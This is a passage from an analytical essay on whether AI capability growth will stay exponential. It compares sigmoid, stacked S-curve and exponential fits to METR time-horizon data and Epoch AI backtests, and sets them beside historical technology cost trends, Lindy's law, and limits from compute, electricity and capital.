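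A nearby ceiling is easier to detect because it slows growth well before the inflection point. The logistic growth rate is r·(1 − x/K), so a doubling time that starts at seven months would lengthen to 7.8 months at a tenth of the ceiling, 9.3 months at a quarter and 14 months at half, which is the inflection point. The doubling time of METR's horizons has shortened instead. If the horizons follow a single logistic curve, they are probably still far below its ceiling.

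### An inflection point in June 2025?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani came to the opposite conclusion in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which appeared in February 2026 and later became a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 frontier models in METR's data and dated its inflection point to 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing for eight months when the paper appeared. They present this more to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are than to make a forecast of their own.

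A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so later models provide a test. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) had 109 minutes. A curve that fits both would be at about 100 minutes in early June and could never rise much above 200. But in December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks. That estimate alone wasn't conclusive, because its 95% interval started at 110 minutes.

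Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper and had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR measured it on the revised tasks, which had raised o3's horizon by 29% and GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentages gives 4.3 to 5.2 hours, which is below even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval, 5.3 hours. When METR left out every task with a public solution or description, the model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, still well over the ceiling. By November, the longest horizon for a public model was 27 hours. The simple sigmoid was wrong, as *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* had pointed out in May by plotting the next released model on the paper's own chart.

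### Why the choice of scale matters

The sigmoid probably went wrong because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in hours, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as that of the first GPT-4. If a curve is 20% too high for both models, the two errors have equal weight on a logarithmic scale, but the squared error in hours is about 650 times as large for GPT-5. The newest models therefore almost entirely determine the shape of a curve fitted in hours.

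One good reason to prefer the logarithmic scale here is that ordinary least squares works best when all the measurements have errors of about the same size. According to METR, the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for the first GPT-4 and from 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. The second interval is about 100 times as wide in minutes, but on a logarithmic scale the two are nearly the same width, each spanning roughly a factor of two in each direction.

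With horizons measured in minutes, 2025 also looked a lot like the middle of an S-curve. The longest horizon rose by about 12 minutes a month from o3 in April to GPT-5 in August, then by about 10 minutes a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. An S-curve grows at a nearly constant rate around its inflection point. But on a logarithmic scale, the same models were only slightly behind the old trend of doubling every seven months, and Opus 4.5 came out within days of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

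The scale also affects which curve seems to fit best. Ge and colleagues compared their curves with METR's by the mean squared error in hours, which puts METR's line at a disadvantage because METR hadn't fitted it to minimise that error. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they scored all the models on the same data they had fitted them to. A curve with more parameters will usually come closer to the data it was fitted to, whether or not it predicts anything.

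### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of base capability, which comes from training larger models on more data, and reasoning capability, which comes from the newer methods behind reasoning models. Each follows its own S-curve, so growth can continue after one levels off, but it ends once both have.

They prove a more general result for the product of any number k of logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly and sufficiently widely spaced. At first all k factors are growing, so the product grows k times as fast as a single factor. Each factor more or less stops contributing to growth after its inflection point. After the last inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple.

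On a logarithmic scale, a product of logistic factors can only bend downward, because the growth rate of every factor only falls. A fixed set of these factors therefore can't explain why progress sped up in 2024. The speedup requires a new source of growth that contributed almost nothing before.

New sources of growth can keep an exponential going for a long time. Suppose a new technique arrives every two years, raises time horizons tenfold over the next two years, and then stops helping. The horizon would double about every seven months on average, which matches METR's original figure, and a log-scale chart would show a nearly straight, slightly wavy line. If the next technique arrived two years late, growth would stop for two years, and no one could have predicted the pause from the earlier data.

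This argument holds even though the simple sigmoid failed. The exponential trend may depend on researchers continuing to make breakthroughs, and a trend line can't show whether they will. But the argument isn't evidence that the breakthroughs are about to stop. Ge and colleagues' two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which the two-part model levels off. METR's November results show no levelling off, but they come only a few months after the forecasts diverge.

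### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis by Moss, shows that different curves are compatible with the same data. METR first estimates each model's time horizon, then fits a line through those estimates. Moss uses the results on individual tasks to jointly estimate the difficulty of each task, the ability of each model and the curve that ability follows over time. Ability is measured on a scale where a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon.

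Moss tried a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. Moss compared them by estimating how well each would predict a single observation left out of the fit. The scores were almost the same, but the forecasts were years apart.

| Curve for ability | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
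| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

Each curve's interval assumes that the curve is right, so it leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is the choice of curve. The straight line implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, but that interval alone makes the future look much more certain than it is.

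The data provided some information. The power law allowed for growth slower or faster than exponential, and the fit favoured somewhat faster. But when Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite at a certain date, the estimated date barely moved from what Moss had assumed before looking at the data.

A METR employee replied that the organisation has data going back to 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the earlier years badly. Moss then added the older models, and the scores were even closer together. The longer record does have a kink, which a single smooth curve fits poorly. Korenblit, commenting on the reanalysis, fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The break fell in early 2024, and ability rose more than seven times as fast after it. In a mix of this model and a single straight line, with weights chosen to predict as well as possible, the broken line received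 64%. Korenblit calls this "a lean, not a clear win". Such a large change of slope improves the fit surprisingly little, most likely because METR has tested few models from before the break.

Moss's comparison was also an easy test for all four curves. It left out one observation at a time and predicted it from others on either side, which any reasonable curve can do. A forecaster has to predict the results of models that come after all those in the data.

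### Testing curves on data they haven't seen

The usual way to make the test harder is to hide part of the data, fit each curve to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden part. This guards against overfitting, in which a flexible curve follows random errors in the data and so predicts new data badly.

In its March 2026 analysis, METR compared about a dozen ways of relating task length to an AI model's chance of success, and scored them on families of tasks left out of the fit. One of the simplest, a logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model, did best. Estimating a separate steepness for each AI model added more noise than information. However, Nguyen and Fithian improved predictions of hidden results with a more flexible curve, which let difficulty rise unevenly with task length. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate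 one to each AI model, whereas Nguyen and Fithian fitted one to all of them together.

Epoch AI applied the idea to growth over time in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a study from April 2026. It used four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On all four scales, steady progress is a straight line. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each, where y is the score and t is time:

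| Curve | Formula or description |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Broken line | a straight line with at most one break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t0 − t) |

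A straight line for METR's horizons on this scale already means exponential growth in hours, so the exponential in the table would mean that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Epoch AI first fitted each curve to only the early data, such as METR's horizons up to January 2024, then used it to predict the results of later models and recorded the errors. It added the next model and repeated the process until the data ran out. This imitates what a forecaster would have had to do at the time. Epoch AI decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead, so it couldn't pick whichever period gave the most interesting result. It also prepared the data in four different ways, because a run of frequent releases can look like faster progress, and checked whether dropping a single data point would change which curve predicted best.

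Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best. Reasoning models started out ahead of non-reasoning models and then improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, unlike in the work developers have trained reasoning models for. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

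This method is much better than judging curves by how closely they fit known data, but it didn't give Epoch AI a precise growth rate. On each measure, some of the other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the reasoning split. Epoch AI also couldn't tell which change caused the speed-up, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning within a few months of each other. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since hardly anyone in early 2024 would have thought to draw a separate line for a kind of model that didn't exist yet.

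None of the eight curves levels off. The split and the broken line could have turned flatter but didn't, which is evidence against a slowdown by early 2026. Six months is too short, however, to detect a distant ceiling. If horizons double every four months and the ceiling is 100 times the present level, a logistic curve is only 2% below the exponential after six months. With a ceiling of ten times the present level, the gap is 15%, still much less than the error in a typical horizon. After two years, the gaps would be 39% for the higher ceiling and 86% for the lower one.

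METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up also counts against a nearby ceiling, because growth on an S-curve slows as it nears its ceiling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so even the lower figure is an acceleration ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI).

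### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Some of these trends were estimated before METR's November results, so those results can be used to test them. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the revised tasks. The table projects the horizon one year ahead from that point using each of METR's doubling times, and includes the ceiling of the simple sigmoid.

| Trend | Longest horizon expected in November 2026 |
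|---|---|
| Sigmoid with an inflection point in June 2025 | at most about 5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days (2019–2025) | 19 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days (since 2023) | 36 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (since 2024) | 89 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours, which falls between the forecasts of the two slower exponentials. It is more than five times the sigmoid's ceiling and less than a third of the fastest exponential's forecast. Of the three exponentials, the one fitted to the shortest record gave the worst forecast.

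The change of tasks complicates the comparison. METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months would have given a horizon of about 52 hours from the same starting point, so the new tasks may well produce lower horizons than the old ones. A shift as large as GPT-5's in the January revision could make either of the middle two rows look best, but the sigmoid would still fail.

Cotra published a forecast in January 2026, before METR measured Opus 4.6. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised that to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, and gave a 60% chance that the figure would be between 15 and 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too low. It looks very good against METR's November figure. She had changed her view too much in response to a single noisy estimate, though again the tasks are not the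 same.

### What to assume when the curves can't decide

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends modelling the process behind a trend or, if nobody understands that process, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest form, a trend that has lasted T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. Counting from 2019, AI's trend has lasted about seven years, so it has a 2/9 chance, or about 22%, of ending within the next two.

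The answer depends heavily on the starting date. The present, faster rate of progress began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, a little over two years ago. Counting from then, the rule gives a nearly 50% chance that this faster rate ends within another two years. Both answers can be right, since progress could fall back to its pre-2024 rate and still be exponential. The rule is only a default for people with no other information, and we know a lot about some of the things AI growth depends on, such as the supply of chips.

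### Rules for the next forecast

These cases suggest four practical rules for anyone fitting a curve to AI progress:

- Fit it to the logarithm of the quantity if the errors are roughly proportional to its size, and fit and score every rival curve on the same scale.
- Compare several curves, including at least one that speeds up and one that levels off.
- Score them on later data, over a period long enough for their forecasts to differ by more than the measurement error.
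- Write down in advance what result would count against each curve.

Forecasters most often skip the last rule, although it takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours now and is doubling every 3.6 months. An exponential gives 86 hours in May 2027 and 272 hours in November 2027. An S-curve with the same growth rate today and a ceiling of 100 hours gives 64 hours in May and 90 in November. The two forecasts would still be too close to tell apart in May. By November, even if measurements could be off by a factor of two in either direction, a result below about 135 hours would count against the exponential, and one above about 180 hours would count against the S-curve.

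METR may struggle to make that measurement. A 272-hour task would take a person nearly seven working weeks, and METR already had few human timings for tasks of eight hours or more.

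## How long have other technologies kept up exponential growth?

Many technologies have become cheaper at a roughly exponential rate for decades. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the cost of a transistor fell about 39% a year over 38 years, and that solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013. Other trends have stopped. The air speed record, for example, hasn't changed since 1976. We can't infer AI's limits from older technologies, but they show how far off trend forecasts tend to be and how badly people can misjudge when a trend will end.

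### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore described growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost changes exponentially with time. The cost's yearly growth rate, μ, is negative if the cost falls.

Wright's law is older. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of aircraft depends on how many manufacturers have already built:

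cost = b·x^(−w)

where x is cumulative output, and b and w are constants. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by a fixed share. If that share is 20%, going from 1,000 units to 2,000 lowers the cost by 20%, and so does going from a million to two million. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

The two laws give the same forecast whenever cumulative output grows exponentially. If a technology's cost falls 10% a year and its cumulative output doubles every three years, the cost also falls 27% with each doubling, so both laws describe the trend correctly. Their forecasts diverge if annual output stops growing. If companies bought the same number of AI chips every year from now on, performance per dollar would keep improving at the old rate under Moore's law, but more and more slowly under Wright's law, because each doubling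 of cumulative output would take longer than the last.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both laws, and four alternatives, on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They scored each formula by how well it predicted later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but predicted so badly that they dropped it. The two laws scored similarly because cumulative output grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology in the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 paper, found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. Neither study provides much evidence about which law to trust after output stops growing, because the data contain few such cases.

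Bill Gates once said that exponential improvement is rare and that computing has "spoiled" people. Nagy and colleagues disagree. In their data, computing stands out for its speed, while products such as beer follow the same kind of curve much more slowly. A few of Farmer and Lafond's estimates show how much the rates differ:

| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year | Noise (σ) |
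|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 37 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Polystyrene | 26 | −6% | 0.09 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 0.02 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | 0.22 |

The last column (σ) is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. A σ of 0.15 means that a typical year's cost is about 15% above or below what the average change would give.

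Epoch AI estimates that AI computing power per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, which means the cost of computing power falls by about a third annually. That is slightly slower than the long-run rate for transistors or memory, so it has precedent. The fivefold yearly growth in training compute has no counterpart in the table, because it also depends on developers spending more each year.

### How quickly trend forecasts go wrong

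Farmer and Lafond treat a cost trend as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + a random shock

In this model, shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage makes solar modules 20% more expensive, the model predicts that their price will fall at the usual rate from the new, higher level rather than return to the old trend line. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest cost rather than the fitted line, and doing so gave more accurate forecasts on average.

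To forecast τ years ahead from m years of data, one takes the average yearly change over those m years, multiplies it by τ and adds it to the latest value. Two errors then build up. The future shocks, each with variance σ², add up to a variance of σ²τ. The estimated average is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/m, and multiplying it by τ multiplies that variance by τ². The variance of the forecast error is the sum of the two:

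σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from misjudging the growth rate.

For solar modules, with σ at 0.15, the formula gives these 95% ranges:

| Years ahead | Range from 5 years of data | Range from 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | within a factor of 1.4 | within a factor of 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
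| 10 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 19 | 5.3 |

A short history hardly matters for next year's forecast, but it matters a great deal for a forecast 20 years out.

Even these ranges are too narrow. Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each time using only earlier costs. The squared errors were about twice what the simple formula predicts, because unusually good years tend to follow one another, as do bad ones. Doubling the variance widens the ten-year range to a factor of almost 10 with five years of data, and 4.5 with 33 years. With only five years of data, σ is also a rough estimate, which adds more error.

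For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress also tended to be slightly slower than predicted. Few of the technologies have records long enough to test this, but we would expect this pattern if some of the exponential trends were slowing.

Fast trends are noisier than slow ones. Farmer and Lafond's fitted relationship between speed and noise implies a σ of about 0.32 for a cost that falls by a third a year. With that much noise and nine years of data on AI chips, even the simple formula gives a four-year forecast a 95% range of a factor of 4.6 in either direction. The trend implies nearly fivefold better performance per dollar by then, so the range runs from almost no improvement to about 23-fold. AI chips may turn out steadier than this, as transistors did, but we can't be sure of that from nine years of data.

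### Solar power and air speed

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters predicting the end of a trend too early. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes a yearly *World Energy Outlook*. In early 2016 the IEA projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year, and that additions would level out and start to decline in 2017 (Business Insider, *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*, 2024). The main scenario in its 2018 outlook had additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018), but the world added 634 GW in 2025.

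Each new IEA outlook started from the latest, higher level of solar installations but projected that installations would then stay roughly flat, as *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* explains. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, found the same pattern in every outlook he checked back to 2002. The agency's forecasts of total energy demand were mostly accurate over the same period, so its general skill at forecasting did not keep it from misjudging a fast-growing technology.

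Extending the trend would have worked better than the IEA's forecast. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy use had grown 42.5% a year for 30 years, and would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at that rate. They warned that they had no good error estimate for this, and that output strays from an exponential more often than cost does. If yearly additions had grown 42.5% a year from 50 GW in 2016, they would have reached about 1,200 GW in 2025. That is almost twice the real figure, but the IEA's 50 GW was too low by a factor of 13.

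The slowdown came in 2026. The IEA expects solar additions to fall 14% to 547 GW, according to Øvrebø (2026) in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it was still forecasting in August. China, the largest market, has stopped guaranteeing solar farms a fixed price, and midday electricity prices have collapsed in provinces with many panels. BloombergNEF says that major markets are reaching saturation and that forecasts have proved too optimistic this time, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

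The IEA now expects the world to add 632 GW of solar capacity in 2030, about the same as in 2025. The agency's record is reason for some suspicion of another flat forecast, but BloombergNEF forecasts a similar 658 GW, and this time the price of midday power is direct evidence of a limit. If both forecasts are right, the world's total solar capacity will keep rising, but in a nearly straight line.

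Air speed records have been level for half a century. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the record as a stack of three or four S-curves. Propeller aircraft improved until they neared their limit, then jets replaced them and improved in turn. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, a record set by an American SR-71 spy plane in 1976. According to the essay, the trend ended because a still faster kind of aircraft would have needed more money and political will than anyone had. If that is right, a chart of past records could not have predicted the end of the trend.

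### Does "every exponential becomes an S-curve" help?

People who insist on S-curves reasonably object that a forecast of endless growth will eventually be wrong, and that investors and governments may act on predicted growth that never happens. They think a forecaster should at least estimate where growth will stop, even if the estimate is poor.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander replies that knowing a trend will eventually level off isn't enough to predict when. In one of his examples, the United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling.

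The solar record supports Alexander's main point, since the IEA's forecasts assumed that growth would end and were much less accurate as a result. But his essay, published in May 2026, also says that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, and within months forecasters were reporting a fall. Assuming a ceiling without evidence is worse than assuming none, but growth can still slow when a forecast has no ceiling. Forecasters can avoid both mistakes by estimating the probability that the trend will end in a given period. Lindy's law, Alexander's default for trends that nobody understands, provides such an estimate.

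### Using a trend's age to predict its remaining life

Alexander illustrates the rule with a geyser. If a sign says it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely, even to someone who knows nothing else about geysers.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the best-known derivation in 1993. Suppose a trend is T years old and will last L years in all. The key assumption is that we are looking at a random moment in its life, so the fraction that has already passed, T/L, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will last at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which means that T/L is at most T/(T + t). Because every fraction is equally likely, the chance of this is

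T/(T + t)

When t equals T, the formula gives one half, so a trend has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The same formula gives the 22% chance, mentioned earlier, that a seven-year-old AI trend ends within two years.

The rule is less informative than it seems, because its 95% range for a trend's remaining life runs from 1/39 of the trend's current age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is from about two months to 273 years.

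Alexander states the "about as long again" rule as an average, but the formula above makes the average remaining life infinite, because it allows a small chance of enormously long lives. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that for the average remaining life to equal the trend's age, the chance of lasting t more years must be the square of T/(T + t). The chance that AI's trend ends within two years would then be 40% rather than 22%.

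### Objections to the rule

Gott's rule has passed some tests. He applied it to 44 Broadway and off-Broadway plays running in 1993, and by 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% ranges. But Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that such tests prove very little. In any large sample picked without regard to age, about half the members will be in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give each member an even chance of doubling its age.

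To make the point, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department in 1999, and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age at the time of the bet, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. By Gott's rule, Gott could expect to gain $3,000 in total, but he declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

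The dog example shows the flaw in the derivation. Once we know that a dog is 12, its chance of reaching 24 depends only on the share of 12-year-old dogs that live that long, and picking a random moment to ask doesn't change that share. The rule is right only if half of all trends that reach any given age last to twice that age. Caves therefore accepts the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale.

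Some AI trends clearly have a time scale. Capital expenditure can keep growing at its present rate for only a few more years before it becomes implausibly large relative to GDP, so the trend's age adds little information about how long it will last. A time scale is much harder to name for researchers' supply of new ideas, so the trend's age is more useful there.

Ord offers a better justification than Gott's assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but we don't know what that chance is. Each year the trend survives makes a high chance less plausible. If we start by treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the chance that the trend ends next year is 1/(n + 2) after n years of survival. For a seven-year-old trend, that is 1/9, or 11%. Our estimate falls as the trend ages because we learn that the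 yearly chance was probably low from the start, even though that chance stays the same.

A weaker form of the rule still holds if the yearly risk rises slowly enough with age. If the risk grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life, the effect disappears. This is a serious worry for trends that use up something finite. Each time the use of electricity or money doubles, it grows by as much as in all the earlier growth combined, so an exponential approaches a fixed limit faster and faster. A long record of such growth can be a sign of robustness, but it also leaves less room to grow.

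### The trends that died early

The lifespans of many similar trends would be a better guide than a trend's age alone, but the available samples over-represent trends that lasted. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find that covered at least ten unbroken years of both costs and output. A technology that improved quickly for four years and then vanished would not be in their database, and few people would have recorded its costs.

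Studying only long-lived trends can greatly overstate how long trends usually last. If every trend had a 10% chance of ending each year, the average trend would last ten years, and only 35% would last at least that long. A researcher who studied only that 35% would find an average life of 20 years, twice the true average.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed their sample further by dropping 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not clearly fallen. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they relied on the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They note that a forecast for nuclear power made in 1980 from its growth in output alone would have been far more optimistic than one made in 2015.

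Their data can also stop before a trend does. Chemicals make up about three-quarters of the remaining 53 technologies, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Those records cover years of steadily falling costs, but not what happened after the 1973 oil crisis drove up the price of the industry's main raw material.

This selection matters less for trends that are already old. Training compute has grown exponentially since 2010, so it is fair to compare it with other trends that lasted at least ten years, though most of those are trends in cost. The faster progress in capability that began with reasoning models is only about two years old. A fair comparison for it would include every trend that looked just as good after two years but had ended by the fifth year, and nobody has compiled that list.

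## What keeps AI growth going, and what could slow or speed it?

Training compute probably can't keep growing fivefold a year beyond the early 2030s, and its growth may well slow sooner. Part of the growth came from running chips for longer and from using a larger share of the world's supply, and neither can continue indefinitely. Slower growth in compute would still be exponential, though. AI may also already be speeding up the research that makes each unit of compute more useful.

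These conclusions come from a causal forecast. The forecaster lists what drives the trend, measures how fast each driver is growing and works out when that growth must stop, rather than just extending a line. This can give rough dates even when several curves fit the data equally well.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow as reinforcement learning took up more of the compute budget. Growth has not slowed so far, although the reasoning is sound. Developers can increase a small part of their spending much faster than the total, but only until that part becomes large.

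### How long can a training run last?

A developer could train a model for two years, but a shorter run would produce a better one. Chips and training methods keep improving, so for a fixed release date, starting earlier allows more training time but means using older chips and methods.

If chips and methods together improve at a rate of g a year, the useful compute of a run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date is proportional to

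L·e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that each year better methods triple the value of compute and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. So g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in both rates, Epoch AI's interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit is soft. By the same formula, a twelve-month run achieves only 6% less than an 8.6-month run. But that is still less, so making runs longer eventually stops adding to growth.

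If training runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, they will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and everything else continued as before, training compute would grow 5/1.4 ≈ 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several sites. Faster progress in methods would lower the limit on run length, because developers would gain more by waiting. If methods improved ninefold a year, the best run length would be 4.8 months.

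### How much of the world's chip supply can one run use?

Training compute for the largest models grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold grows 2.5-fold. The share of a year's new computing power needed to train one of these models therefore doubles every year.

The largest training runs use a small share of the computing power that companies buy each year. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so companies must have bought about 13 million that year. If purchases grow 2.5-fold, companies will buy about 33 million in 2026. Running for a year at 35% utilisation, those chips could perform about 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP. A training run that kept to the fivefold trend in December 2026 would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 1.4% of that.

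The table shows how long the doubling could continue from different starting shares. The middle column stops at 20% of the world's operating AI compute, which is more than the 10% to 15% that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025.

| Share today | Years until 20% | Years until 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| 1% | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 1.4% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 3% | 2.7 | 5.1 |
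| 10% | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Starting from 1.4%, a single run would reach 20% in late 2030 and 100% in early 2033. Developers can also use chips bought in earlier years, but that adds only about eight months. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves the date by just one year, so the result is far less sensitive to errors than the ceiling of a fitted S-curve.

### The leading companies' share

The same problem arises for whole companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled each year. At those rates, a combined share of 20% would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If growth in the world's total slows to 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, the two companies would need all of the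 world's AI compute in less than three and a half years.

Their share still seems to be rising. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both well above the 1.7-fold growth in the technology giants' capital expenditure.

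Once the leading companies can't take a larger share of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, spending on AI chips and data centres would have to grow 2.7-fold a year to keep that supply growing fourfold. A trillion dollars in 2027 would become $7.2 trillion in 2029, about a fifth of US GDP. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy. It also stresses that slower growth would not be a "wall", because even flat spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

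### Chips, electricity, construction and capital

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026, and the price of renting them rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) the world can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The gap can't keep widening threefold a year, so prices will have to rise, companies will have to ration use, or demand will have to grow more slowly.

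Using the chips better can ease the shortage. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

Electricity is a harder limit in the long run. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later. If it kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need about 460 GW by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. At 12 GW, capacity would have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the company already expects growth to slow.

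A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, so work on the sites that could set records in 2028 must already have begun. This gives forecasters some warning. If the record doubles every seven months from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents, it should reach about 6 million by January 2028. Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to be larger than Colossus 2 by then, should have 3.7 million. Unless a bigger site opens first, the doubling time will lengthen to almost 11 months.

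AI spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. This spending now takes up most of the technology giants' operating profits, so faster growth would depend on higher revenue or more money from investors.

### What would slower compute growth do to progress?

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. With compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. The table shows how different limits would change this rate, assuming for simplicity that methods improve independently of compute.

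| Scenario | Training compute (yearly factor) | Methods (yearly factor) | Effective compute (yearly factor) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 5 | 3 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6 | 3 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Training compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 4.1 |
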